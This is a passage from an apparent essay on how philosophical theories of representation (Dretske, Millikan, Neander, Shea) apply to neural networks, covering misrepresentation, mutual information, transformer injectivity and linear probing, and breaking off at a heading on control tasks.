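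A defender of Dretske could reply that training the network on the fox is different from just showing it the fox. Training on the fox with the label "fox" would have made the unit less likely to fire for it, while the label "dog" would have made the unit more likely to. But then the standard comes from the labels and not from what triggered the unit during training. Fodor worried that such a standard depends on the teacher's intention that the child should learn "dog", which presupposes the kind of content the theory is meant to explain. The worry applies to image classifiers whose labels people chose. A language model can learn without a labeller because the next word of the text serves as the right answer, although people wrote the text.

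### Recruiting an indicator

Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) uses a state's effect on behaviour, instead of a teacher, to fix its content. A state acquires the function of indicating something when the system recruits it, because of what it indicates, to cause a movement. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, illustrates this with an animal that has one internal state when a peanut is on its left and another when the peanut is on its right. Rewards gradually connect these states to reaching left and reaching right. The animal then reaches left when the first state occurs, partly because that state indicated a peanut on the left during learning. If the state later occurs when there is no peanut on the left, it is false.

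Something similar happens when researchers freeze a trained network and train only a new output layer. The existing units already indicate various properties, and training gives more weight to those that help with the new task. Ordinary training is different because the weights start at random and few units indicate anything useful at first. Shea points out that in such cases the correlation can develop while the system learns to use it, so an indicator need not exist before it is recruited.

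The rule for updating weights shows how the two develop together. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in the direction that reduces the loss, a number that measures how bad the outputs are. For a weight w that feeds into a unit with activation h, the change is

Δw = −η × (∂L/∂h) × (∂h/∂w)

Here L is the loss and η is the step size. ∂L/∂h is how much the loss changes when the activation rises slightly, which depends on how later layers use the unit. ∂h/∂w is how much the activation changes when the weight does, which depends on what earlier layers pass on. Training therefore adjusts what the unit responds to according to how later layers use it, while those layers are changing too.

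Dretske's requirement of certainty is also a difficulty here, because during recruitment the state must never occur without the fact it indicates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* reports that Fodor doubted this condition is met often enough. Networks rarely meet it, because their units are unreliable for much of training.

### What a state was selected for

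Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander based content on selected functions, which do not require certainty. A thing's selected function is the effect earlier things of its type had that explains why the type survived. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals survive, so only the pumping is their function.

Millikan and Neander disagree about what a frog's visual state represents when the frog darts out its tongue at something small, dark and moving. Millikan looks at the system that uses the state, which she calls its consumer. Catching things helped frogs to survive only when those things were food, so the state means "frog food". Neander looks at the system that produces the state. The frog's visual system cannot detect nutrients, so evolution could not have selected it for responding to them, and the state means something like "small, dark and moving".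 If an experimenter flicks a small black pellet past the frog, the state is false on Millikan's account and true on Neander's.

In a network, the later layers are the consumer of a unit's activation, and the earlier layers are its producer. The update rule above has a term for each, so it does not support either account over the other.

But gradient descent may not count as selection. Natural selection preserves variants that have already done well, whereas gradient descent keeps a single network and calculates which small change would improve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Justin Garson's proposal that retaining some things rather than others counts as selection, even if nothing is copied. Shea avoids the question by treating learning from feedback as a separate source of functions. Harding adds that whole models undergo selection, since less successful ones soon fall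 out of use.

### Correlations that explain success

Shea begins with the task functions of the whole system. A task function is an outcome that the system produces robustly, across a range of inputs and conditions, and that some process has stabilised. The process can be natural selection, learning from feedback or, in an organism, the outcome's contribution to survival. An outcome somebody designed the system to produce also counts, although a designer's intentions cannot be the original source of content.

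He then asks which correlations explain how the system achieves the outcome. A state F carries exploitable information about a condition G if, for a single underlying reason, P(G|F) is higher than P(G) throughout some region, or lower throughout it. A region can be a stretch of time and space or a set of cases. This definition is very broad, so most such information is not content. F represents G if the correlation between them helps explain the system's success without relying on a further correlation.

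The frog's state, for instance, correlates with little black things, but that correlation explains how the frog gets fed only if we add that such things are often nutritious. The correlation with flying nutritious objects explains it directly. Shea accepts that the content remains somewhat vague, since "fly" describes it as well as "flying nutritious object" does.

Under this method, a unit can represent something other than what it correlates with most strongly, which is often a pattern in the previous layer. Shea discusses ALCOVE, a small neural network that models how people sort objects into categories. Suppose it has learned to put objects into box A or box B. Each unit in its middle layer becomes active for one particular object. The unit's activity correlates most strongly with a pattern of activity in the input layer, less strongly with the object's visible features, still less with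 the object itself, and least with the object's category. Shea concludes that the unit represents the object, because the best explanation of the sorting is that the network registers features, identifies the object, then assigns it to a category.

Shea also suggests a fallible test, which is to find the correlation that would most improve the system's performance if strengthened and most harm it if weakened. We can apply the first half of this test to the horse unit described earlier, which fires for 95 per cent of horses, 80 per cent of cows at night and 1 per cent of other images. Suppose the classifier's task is to identify horses, and it answers "horse" whenever the unit fires.

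| Unit's behaviour | Images the classifier gets right |
|---|---|
| As it is now | 94.25% |
| Fires for all horses or cows at night, and nothing else | 95% |
| Fires for all horses, and nothing else | 100% |

The classifier would improve far more if the unit correlated perfectly with "horse" than if it correlated perfectly with "horse, or cow at night", even though the unit currently carries more information about the latter. The unit therefore represents horses, and its response to a cow at night is an error that explains the classifier's wrong answer.

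### One network, several tasks

The horse example assumes that we know the task. In machine learning, as Harding notes, the loss defines the task explicitly, but a language model may go through several stages of training with different losses. In pretraining, BERT learned to fill in missing words and to judge whether one sentence followed another. In Harding's example, developers then fine-tune it (train it further on a narrower task) to judge whether sentences are grammatical.

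These tasks can set different standards for the same state. Suppose BERT has a state that normally occurs for verbs, and that the noun "waltzes" triggers it in the sentence discussed earlier. If the state leads BERT to reject the sentence, the state fails by the standard of fine-tuning. It might have been harmless in pretraining if it rarely affected BERT's predictions of missing words. Shea allows a system to have conflicting task functions, as when a rat learns to press a lever that stimulates its brain but does nothing for its survival. On this view, we would have to say which task we are explaining before calling BERT's state a mistake.

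In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from instructions or examples in its input, without a change to its weights. It is unclear whether this kind of learning sets a standard at all. Harding leaves open whether it can stabilise a function, and Shea's discussion of imitation suggests that it often cannot. If a person copies a behaviour without receiving feedback on it, learning from feedback has not stabilised that behaviour. A model that reads five solved examples and answers a sixth question has likewise received no feedback on its answer.

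The model might instead inherit a function from pretraining, which stabilised its general ability to continue patterns in text. But Shea observes that a general learning mechanism gives its products only a vague function, such as tracking something useful. Likewise, the function of continuing a pattern may not determine which of two properties a state represents if the model could continue the pattern correctly by tracking either one.

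Next-word prediction also raises the question of whether a model's states are about the world. In *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, Steve says that a language model that writes "the earth is flat" may be doing well by its own standard if those words come next. Shea's test gives a similar result. Suppose a state occurs when a model reads "It is raining in Oslo" and helps it to predict words such as "umbrella". If the sentence comes from a novel, the predictions would get better if the state depended more closely on what the novel describes, and worse if it depended more closely on the actual weather.

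Later training can change what a model's states represent. According to Harding, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model needs a task involving the world for its states to represent the world, and that current fine-tuning methods encourage such tasks. If developers reward a model for correct answers about the weather, a state that tracks the weather helps it succeed. If people instead reward answers that sound plausible, training may stabilise a state that tracks plausibility.

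### Properties that coincide in training

Even a single, explicit loss cannot distinguish two properties that always occur together in the training data. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 pictures of horses, all with the photographer's name in one corner, and 1,000 pictures of other things without the name. A simple classifier has one detector for the shape of a horse and another for the name, and it adds up their outputs:

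score = a × shape + b × name

The network outputs "horse" if the score is above 1. Both detectors give 0 for every picture of anything other than a horse. We train only the weights a and b, and stop when pictures of horses score 4. The table shows three versions of this training.

| Version | Final a | Final b | Score for a horse without the name | Score for a car with the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
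| Both detectors output 1 for the horse pictures, and both weights start at 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The same, but the name detector outputs 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both detectors output 1, but a starts at 3 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

All three classifiers get every training picture right. The first classifies anything with either property as a horse. The second misses the horse without the name and classifies the car as a horse, while the third gets both right. They differ because of the strength of their detectors and their starting weights, since all three were trained on the same pictures and labels.

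Fodor used such coincidences to argue that selection leaves content undetermined. If flies and small, dark, moving things always coincided in the frog's habitat, snapping at one was as useful as snapping at the other. The standard reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a trait is selected for a property only if that property helped cause the selection. By this measure, training selected the first classifier for using both properties equally, the second mainly for using the name, and the third mainly for using the shape.

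This still does not determine what the name detector represents. On Neander's account, it represents the name, because it does not respond to horses as such, so it is correct about the car. On Millikan's account, it means "horse" and is wrong about the car, because the later layers' use of it reduced the loss when the picture was labeled "horse", and people gave pictures that label because they showed horses.

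Shea's account agrees with Millikan's if the task is to identify horses. The detector's correlation with horses then explains the correct answers directly, whereas its correlation with the name explains them only because the name accompanied horses. But training would have stabilised the same outputs if the task were to identify that photographer's work. Only the developers' intentions distinguish the two tasks. Without appealing to those intentions, Shea could accept that the content is indeterminate, as he does for a toy robot that moves along a line to its charging point. The robot's internal state could mean "charging point" or "place worth reaching", because the two have always coincided in the robot's history.

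When two properties coincide in training, researchers can test the network on inputs where they differ. In the fixed-rule experiment by Ilyas and colleagues described earlier, the visible animal and the faint pattern both predicted the label during training, but they predicted different labels in ordinary test pictures. The network did far better than chance on those pictures, so training had made it sensitive to the faint patterns even though the animal, which is much more obvious to people, also predicted the training labels.

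An experiment like this shows which property a network responds to, which is the evidence Neander's account needs. It cannot show whether her account or Millikan's is correct, because both give the same answer about which property the name detector responds to but differ on whether the detector represents that property.

### Near and distant causes

Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them towards magnetic north and so down into low-oxygen sediment, where they can survive. A bar magnet held nearby can lead the bacteria upwards to their death. Dretske asked in 1986 whether the magnets would then be misrepresenting anything. They would be if their function is to indicate low-oxygen sediment, but if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they would be representing it correctly even though the bacteria die.

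Dretske's solution was to require that a creature be able to learn new ways of detecting the same distant thing, so that there is no fixed list of nearby signs that its state could represent instead. Barry Loewer objected that the list is complete when the creature dies. A network's list is complete when its training ends, so the horse unit could still represent a long list of pixel patterns. Dretske later dropped learning as a condition for having content at all.

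Neander's solution, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, relies on the difference between means and ends. A visual state represents a distant thing C and not a nearby sign of C if:

- selection favoured the system for producing the state in response to C; and
- if selection also favoured producing it in response to the nearby sign, this was because doing so was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

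Training made the horse unit sensitive to certain pixel patterns as a means of responding to horses, so the unit means "horse". Fodor's theory gave the opposite result, because under it the link from pixel patterns was basic. The photographer's name fits the condition less easily than pixel patterns do, because it only appears beside the horse and is not a step in the causal chain from the horse to the unit.

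For Shea, how distant a representation's content is from the input depends on the outcome to be explained. If the task is to identify horses, a correlation with horses explains success more directly than one with pixel patterns. The pixel patterns labelled "horse" have little in common except that they come from pictures of horses, and Shea argues that arbitrary lists make poor explanations. This is one reply to the objection that horses play no part in the loss because it depends only on pixels and labels.

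In a pretrained language model, the outcome is a correct prediction of text, so the directly explanatory property will often belong to the text, though it can be distant from the individual words. Othello-GPT, for example, predicts moves. Whether a move is legal depends on which squares are black, white or blank, so a state that tracks a square's contents helps explain the correct predictions directly. Unlike Fodor's theory, Shea's account therefore supports the claim that the model represents the board.

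### Content that activations do not reveal

All these theories make content depend on facts that we cannot learn from the network's present state. Suppose we have the weights of the classifier with the horse unit, but no record of its training. The unit's response to a cow at night is an error if its task is to find horses, but not if its task is to find large animals. The network's activations would be the same in both cases, and so would the results of any probe or intervention on the frozen network. John concludes in *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* that interpretability researchers who accept such a theory have to study the pressures in training as well as the finished network.

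A more extreme case is Swampman, an exact copy of the philosopher Donald Davidson that comes into existence by accident. Swampman has no history, so on most teleological theories his thoughts have no content, although he talks just as Davidson would. Many people find this hard to believe. A related objection is that science should classify things by what they can cause, and Swampman's states can cause whatever Davidson's can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that biologists do not follow this rule, since they still count a failing kidney as a kidney even though it can no longer do what healthy ones do.

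Shea softens the result by allowing recent learning to establish functions. He imagines two monkeys that lightning creates in a swamp, one of which reaches for grapes while the other always reaches 15 degrees to the right of them. At first, we have no basis for saying that either is making a mistake. Once the first monkey has eaten some grapes and learned from doing so, reaching them becomes a task function. A frozen network that came about by accident would not gain task functions this way, because it would never learn from its outputs.

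A commenter on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* rejects any appeal to history because people can be wrong about whether something is a star or a comet even though the difference never mattered to their ancestors. Learning from feedback partly answers this objection, since learning astronomy can give someone functions that evolution did not. Shea keeps history because he thinks the alternatives are too permissive. Almost any output would be useful in some possible future, so functions based on what would be useful include too much, and they do not explain why the system behaves as it does now.

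Another objection is that the network may have no content for its history to determine. Salay (2021), in *How Reductive Analyses Are Confused and How to Fix Them*, argues that Shea shows only that it can be useful to describe internal mechanisms as representations. In her view, he assumes from the start that these mechanisms really have content, and physical causes alone produce the behaviour.

Harding avoids the need for a training record by stipulating the task, which consists of a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. A researcher who found the unlabelled file could then test whether the classifier uses information about horses to identify horses, or information about large animals to identify large animals. But the researcher's choice of task would determine whether the unit's response to a cow at night was a mistake.

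## Mutual information in deterministic networks

Most of the theories discussed so far start from states that carry information about a property and then add a condition, such as a training history or a task. When the state is a whole layer of a language model, the requirement to carry information rules out almost no candidates. If we treat activations as exact real numbers, every layer carries as much information about any property as the input text does, even before training.

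### Why processing cannot add information

Let X be the input text, Z a property such as the part of speech of its last word, and h the activation of some layer. The network computes h from X alone, so once we know X, h gives no further information about Z. In symbols, I(Z;h|X) = 0.

The information that X and h together carry about Z equals the information in one of them plus whatever the other adds. We can start with either:

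I(Z;X,h) = I(Z;X) + I(Z;h|X)
I(Z;X,h) = I(Z;h) + I(Z;X|h)

Since I(Z;h|X) is zero, it follows that

I(Z;h) = I(Z;X) − I(Z;X|h)

Mutual information is never negative, so I(Z;h) ≤ I(Z;X). This is the data-processing inequality. As Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, point out, it applies again at each layer:

I(Z;X) ≥ I(Z;h₁) ≥ I(Z;h₂) ≥ …

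A deep layer therefore never carries more information about part of speech than a shallow one, however much grammatical analysis the network does in between.

The term I(Z;X|h) is the information about Z that the layer loses. It is zero if the layer is injective, meaning that distinct inputs always give distinct activations. Each activation then identifies its input, so I(Z;h) = I(Z;X) for every property Z. Similarly, a telephone directory sorted by name carries as much information about who owns a given number as one sorted by number, although finding the owner takes much longer.

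### BERT and the original sentence

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) applied this reasoning to BERT in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They proposed that probing is best understood as estimating the mutual information between a property and an activation. On this view, researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex, because a probe's loss gives only a lower bound on the mutual information. It also doesn't matter whether the network or the probe computed the part of speech, since the mutual information is the same in both cases.

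Pimentel and colleagues assumed that BERT gives every word in every sentence a unique vector. Under this assumption, BERT is injective, so we know before running any probe that its activations carry exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does. They concluded that looking for syntax in BERT's activations is "nonsensical" if finding syntax means finding mutual information. A perfect probe would measure how much a sentence reveals about its words' parts of speech, which is a fact about the language.

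Their experiments show how far real probes are from perfect. They compared a multilingual version of BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. They assume that BERT's vector identifies the word, so it must carry at least as much information as the word's fastText vector. Yet the estimated information about part of speech was higher for BERT in only five of eleven languages. In Turkish, the probe left 0.36 bits of uncertainty with BERT's vectors and 0.23 bits with fastText's. Pimentel and colleagues attribute such results to the difficulty of training a good probe on limited data. They suggest that researchers study how easy the information is to extract, but leave it to others to define ease of extraction.

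The argument assumes that different sentences always produce different vectors. In support, the paper notes that there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors, and that vectors drawn at random from a normal distribution would never coincide. But having room for distinct vectors does not guarantee that a network produces them, since a network with the same space of vectors could output zero for every sentence.

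### The injectivity theorem

*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves a uniqueness theorem for decoder-only transformers, the design behind most current language models. In these models, the vector at each position depends only on the text up to that position, so only the last vector reflects the whole prompt. By this theorem, if the initial weights come from a continuous distribution and training runs for any finite number of steps, then with probability one no two prompts up to a fixed length have the same last vector. The theorem does not directly cover BERT, because its vectors depend on the text on both sides of a word.

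A network with one weight w, which it multiplies by an input of 1, 2 or 3, illustrates the idea behind the proof. Two different inputs give the same output only if w is exactly 0, which happens with probability 0 when w is drawn at random from a continuous distribution.

For a transformer, let θ stand for all the weights, and take the squared distance between the last vectors of two prompts s and s′:

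d(θ) = ‖h(s; θ) − h(s′; θ)‖²

Nikolaou and colleagues show that this distance is a real-analytic function of the weights, meaning that a power series gives its values around any point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve drawn on paper has no area. Finding one choice of weights that separates the two prompts rules out the first possibility. If the prompts differ in their last token, we can choose weights that let that token's vector pass through unchanged. If they differ earlier, we can choose weights that make an attention head, which moves information between positions, copy the token at the first difference. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the weights that merge at least one pair still form a set with no volume, and random initialisation avoids it.

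The trained weights also avoid collisions with probability one, even though gradient descent does not choose them at random. Each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), and the theorem requires the step size η to lie between 0 and 1. This operation can stretch and bend the space of weights, but it is locally reversible almost everywhere, so it cannot map a region that has volume into a set that has none, such as the set where collisions occur.

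Someone could still build a collision by hand, for instance by giving two tokens the same initial vector. The proof also treats weights and activations as real numbers. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) extends the result to each layer separately and to Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. He notes, however, that the theory does not cover rounding during training or capping large gradients.

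### Searching for collisions and recovering the text

Because real models round their numbers, Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in practice. They ran 100,000 prompts from web pages, Wikipedia, computer code and other text through six language models and made about 5 billion comparisons between the resulting vectors. They counted two vectors as colliding if they were less than 10⁻⁶ apart, and found no collisions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last.

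They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and added every possible next token to each. This gave more than 343 billion pairs for each of GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B, again without a collision. Even this is a small sample, since Gemma3-1B has over 34 billion pairs of one-token prompts alone.

The algorithm SIPIT recovers a prompt from the vectors at all its positions in one layer. Suppose the vocabulary is a, b and c and the prompt is "ab". The vector at the first position depends only on the first token, so the algorithm runs the model on a, b and c until one of them reproduces that vector. Once it finds a, it runs the model on "aa", "ab" and "ac" until one of them reproduces the vector at the second position. It uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's activations in an average of 28 seconds,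 whereas trying tokens in random order took over an hour.

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) used a different search on GPT-2's last layer. The search recovered 66.9 per cent of ten-token prompts exactly, and 97.5 per cent with more search steps and 10,000 candidate tokens per position instead of 2,000. SIPIT recovered every prompt on which the two methods were compared, so the failures came from the search and not from missing information.

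*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that the proof extends to the probabilities that a model assigns to the next token. In exact arithmetic, these probabilities also identify the prompt, so they carry information about the part of speech of its third word even if that word has no noticeable effect on the prediction.

Nikolaou and colleagues say that injectivity gives probing a sound foundation, because a probe that fails does not fail for lack of information. Pimentel and colleagues drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same property. Both conclusions follow from it. If the information is always present, we learn nothing new about the layer's mutual information from whether a probe succeeds or fails.

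### Ten bits in every layer

Suppose a language model receives one of 1,024 equally likely prompts. The entropy of the prompt is log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. If the layers are injective, learning a layer's last vector removes all of this uncertainty, so

I(X;h) = 10 − 0 = 10 bits

This holds for every layer, whether the model is trained or has random weights. It also holds for information about particular properties. The table shows how much information the text, and therefore every layer, carries about four of them.

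| Property | Prompts that have it | Information in the text and in every layer |
|---|---|---|
| The last word is a noun | 512 | 1.00 bit |
| A coin landed heads when we labelled the prompt | 512 | 1.00 bit |
| The prompt mentions rain | 64 | 0.34 bits |
| It is one particular prompt | 1 | 0.01 bits |

These figures depend only on how many prompts have the property. Once we have labelled the prompts by coin toss, the layer carries as much information about those labels as about nouns. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to divide the prompts into those that have a property and those that do not, and each layer carries complete information about every one. Dretske's stricter condition does not rule out any of them, because an exact vector determines with certainty whether its prompt has each property.

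If mutual information were enough for representation, each layer would therefore represent every property of the prompt, whether or not the network had been trained. A threshold would not help, because requiring at least half a bit would exclude "mentions rain" and keep the coin tosses. Dividing the mutual information by the property's entropy would not help either, because this gives the share of the uncertainty that the layer removes, which is 100 per cent for all four properties.

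The text alone does not determine some properties, such as whether it is really raining in Oslo. The layer carries exactly the same partial information about them as the text does.

### Infinite information from continuous inputs

With continuous inputs, the mutual information between a layer and its input is usually infinite. Suppose an input x is equally likely to be any real number between 0 and 1, and a unit computes h = 0.001x. Multiplying by 0.001 narrows the range but keeps every value distinct, so we can recover x exactly if we know h exactly. The first ten binary digits of x provide 10 bits of information, the first thousand provide 1,000, and the digits never end.

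Goldfeld and Polyanskiy give a general theorem of this kind. For continuous inputs and almost all choices of weights, I(X;h) is infinite at every layer if the activation function (the function a unit applies to its weighted sum) is smooth and always increasing, like the S-shaped tanh. If we instead treat the n different inputs in a dataset as the only possible ones, I(X;h) is log₂ n at every layer, as in the example with 1,024 prompts. In both cases, I(X;h) does not depend on what the network has learned.

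### What binning and noise measure

This fact undercut a well-known theory of why deep learning works. The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced in 1999, is a method for finding a state that carries as little information as possible about an input X while keeping enough information about a target Y. In 2017, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that neural networks do something similar without being explicitly trained to. They trained a small classifier on 4,096 possible inputs and plotted I(X;h) and I(Y;h) for each layer. Both rose at first, and then I(X;h) fell for most of training. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby took this fall as evidence that the network was discarding irrelevant information, and argued that this compression explains why deep networks do well on new inputs.

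Andrew Saxe and colleagues challenged this in 2018. They found compression in networks with tanh but not in similar networks with ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. They also found networks that compressed and did badly on new inputs, and networks that did well without compressing.

The measurements had a more basic problem. The classifier used tanh and had 4,096 equally likely inputs, so the true value of I(X;h) was 12 bits at every layer throughout training. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had divided each unit's range into 30 equal bins and treated all values in a bin as the same. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues repeated the measurement with bins of different sizes and got very different curves. With very small bins, the estimate stayed close to 12 bits in all the hidden layers at almost every stage of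 training.

The binned information measures how tightly the activations cluster. Suppose training moves the vectors of all 512 prompts that end in a noun into one bin, and the vectors of the other 512 into a second bin. The binned information falls to 1 bit, although the exact vectors still carry 10. If the vectors spread out again until each has its own bin, the binned information returns to 10 bits.

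Binned information is therefore sensitive to training, but it also depends on the researcher's choice of bins. Multiplying a layer's activations by ten and dividing the next layer's weights on them by ten leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but it can put vectors that shared a bin into different bins. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy note that binned information also does not obey the data-processing inequality. Each layer receives the exact activations rather than the binned ones, so two vectors that share a bin in one layer can fall into different bins in a later layer.

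Adding random noise to the activations also makes the mutual information finite and dependent on the weights. If a researcher adds the noise only when measuring, its size is as arbitrary as the width of a bin. Goldfeld and colleagues instead made it part of the network, adding it to every unit during training and use. A moderate amount of noise hardly affected a network that classified handwritten digits, which made about 50 errors on the test images without noise and 51 with it.

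In these noisy networks, mutual information really can fall, and it did so when inputs of the same class moved close enough together for the noise to blur them. In a network with a single unit, information rose and then fell when the noise was small, but only rose when the noise was larger. Compression had no simple connection with accuracy on new inputs. When Goldfeld and colleagues trained the classifier to prevent tight clusters, compression almost disappeared and accuracy rose from 97 to 98 per cent.

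Most artificial networks compute the same activation every time they receive the same input, which makes mutual information difficult to apply to them. Neurons in a brain are noisy, so theories such as Eliasmith's can use mutual information there without this difficulty.

Even an ideal measurement of compression would not pick out the states that interest us. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios*, consider tasks in which each input has exactly one correct label. In such a task, a state could copy the correct label on a random half of occasions and be blank on the rest. All its information about the input would be information about the label, so no state with as little information about the input could carry more about the label. The state would be optimal by the standard of the information bottleneck, but it would be an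 implausible model of how a network recognises anything.

### Rounding and near-collisions

Networks store activations with limited precision, so two vectors that differ in theory can become identical. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) proves that this can happen with long prompts. It compares a sequence of tokens with a copy in which the last token is repeated. If the influence of a token's position fades with distance, the last vectors of the two sequences get closer as the sequences grow, until the difference is too small to store. In Gemma 7B, the last vectors for a string of ones and the same string with an extra one came close to this limit at a length of about 50. Adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors apart.

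Rare tokens can cause a similar problem. *TIDE* (2026) reports pairs of tokens whose vectors stayed very close together in almost every layer of a billion-parameter language model, because training had rarely adjusted their initial vectors.

Such cases appear to be uncommon in ordinary text. Von Strauss tested models from the Llama and Qwen families on samples drawn from 100,000 film reviews and web texts and found no collisions, even after rounding each number in an activation to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced a few, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found none in models with 4-bit weights, but rounding the weights is less drastic than rounding the activations, which can still take many values when computed from rounded weights.

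A few collisions also barely reduce mutual information. If rounding merges two of the 1,024 prompts, an observer who sees their shared vector is left with 1 bit of uncertainty. This happens for only 2 of the 1,024 prompts, so the layer still carries 9.998 of 10 bits. Whole layers therefore barely differ in mutual information, even on real hardware.

### Single units and subspaces

A single unit can lose much more. A unit whose value is stored in 16 bits carries at most 16 bits of information, whereas a prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 could contain nearly 340. The activation function can also discard information. If a ReLU unit outputs zero for 512 of our prompts and a different positive number for each of the others, it carries 5.5 of the 10 bits.

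Goldfeld and colleagues found this contrast between layers and units in their digit-reading network. Even when they recorded only whether each unit's value was positive, the pattern across a whole layer distinguished almost all of 10,000 images. But the binned information in most individual third-layer units fell gradually during training.

Mutual information can distinguish between units, so it is more useful for parts of a network than for whole layers. One unit might carry 0.9 bits about whether the last word is a noun while another carries 0.1, and training might change both figures. Someone applying an information-based theory could then start with the first unit and test whether it meets the theory's other conditions for representation.

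But looking at a smaller part of a layer does not by itself lose information. Suppose we replace each of the layer's 1,024 vectors with a single number, its position along a randomly chosen direction. Two different vectors get the same number only if the direction is exactly perpendicular to their difference. There are only 523,776 pairs of vectors, so with probability one every vector gets a different number. In exact arithmetic, an arbitrary one-dimensional subspace therefore carries all 10 bits, including everything about nouns and the coin tosses. It loses information only if we round the result or add noise, so the answer again depends on how finely we measure.

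Measuring units one at a time can also miss information that they carry together. Suppose each of two units is on for half of the prompts, independently of the other, and the last word is a noun exactly when only one of them is on. Neither unit alone carries any information about whether the last word is a noun, but together they carry the full bit. When a single unit loses information, the disjunction problem returns, as it did for the horse unit.

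The choice of precision would be less arbitrary if it were based on the network itself. We could base it on how far apart two activations must be before the later layers respond differently. A difference in the tenth decimal place would then count only if it affected those layers. But this would replace mutual information with a measure of what a particular system can do with the activation. V-information, discussed below, is such a measure because it counts only what a chosen family of decoders can extract.

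## What linear decodability shows

Interpretability researchers rarely estimate mutual information. They usually test whether a linear probe can predict a property from a network's activations, which is a stricter criterion. In the earlier example, two units are each on for half of the prompts, and the last word is a noun exactly when only one of them is on. Together the units carry the full bit of information about whether the last word is a noun, but no weighted sum of the two separates nouns from other words. The best linear probe gets three of the four combinations right.

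Suppose a later layer also has a third unit that is on when both of the others are on and off otherwise. A linear probe can now compute unit 1 + unit 2 − 2 × unit 3, which is 1 for every noun and 0 for every other word. The third unit adds no information, because the first two determine it, but it makes the property linearly decodable. Researchers take linear decodability as a sign that information is explicit because the network has already combined the units, so the probe only has to compute a weighted sum.

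### Training and testing a linear probe

A linear probe turns an activation h into a probability for each possible label:

p(label | h) = softmax(Ah + b)

The matrix A has a row of weights for each label, b adds a constant to each label's score, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts only A and b. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes for twelve properties, including part of speech, at 19 stages in the training of two language models. They scored each probe on held-out data and subtracted the score of a second probe trained on random labels.

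Linear decodability can favour one description of a state over another even when the state carries full information about both. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) discusses Othello-GPT, in which linear probes distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. Linear probes for whether a piece belonged to the current player or the opponent reached 99 per cent at the fourth layer. (The earlier probes with a 1.7 per cent error rate were nonlinear.) A piece's colour follows from whose piece it is and whose turn it is, but working it out takes the same kind of step as in the noun example. This difference in linear decodability is a reason to describe the content as "mine" rather than "black".

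A probe's failure to decode information does not show that the activations lack it. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compared probes trained to predict DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions from the language model's activations as it reasoned. A linear probe was right 31.85 per cent of the time, and an attention probe, which can combine activations from many positions, was right 87.98 per cent of the time. When trained on random labels, the attention probe did no better than chance.

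Linear probes do not always succeed. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) tested 25 models on 67 datasets of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The probes succeeded on 13.4 per cent of the datasets for Pythia-14m and 94.0 per cent for Qwen3-14B.

### Cover's counting result

A linear probe with enough weights can fit almost any labels in its training data. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof of the relevant result, which is due to the information theorist Thomas Cover. Take p points in N dimensions, in general position, which roughly means that there are no coincidental alignments. There are 2ᵖ ways to divide them into two classes. A flat boundary through the origin can separate this many of them:

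C(p, N) = 2 × [(p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose N−1)]

The proof adds one point at a time. If a boundary that produces a separable division of the existing points can pass through the new point, shifting the boundary slightly can put that point in either class, so the one division becomes two; otherwise it remains one.

The constant b in a probe lets its boundary lie away from the origin, which has the same effect as adding a dimension. For four points in a plane, N is therefore 3, and the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 divisions. When the points are the four combinations of our two units, the two divisions a probe cannot make are the noun pattern and its reverse.

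An activation in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 numbers. A linear probe can separate any labelling of up to 4,097 such activations in general position, and half of all labellings of 8,194. If we trained a probe on all 1,024 prompts discussed earlier, it could therefore match the coin tosses perfectly. If we trained it on 800 prompts and tested it on the other 224, it would get about half of the held-out tosses right. Only accuracy on held-out inputs counts as evidence of linear decodability. By that standard the coin tosses are not linearly decodable, although every injective layer carries complete information about them.

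### Control tasks and selectivity

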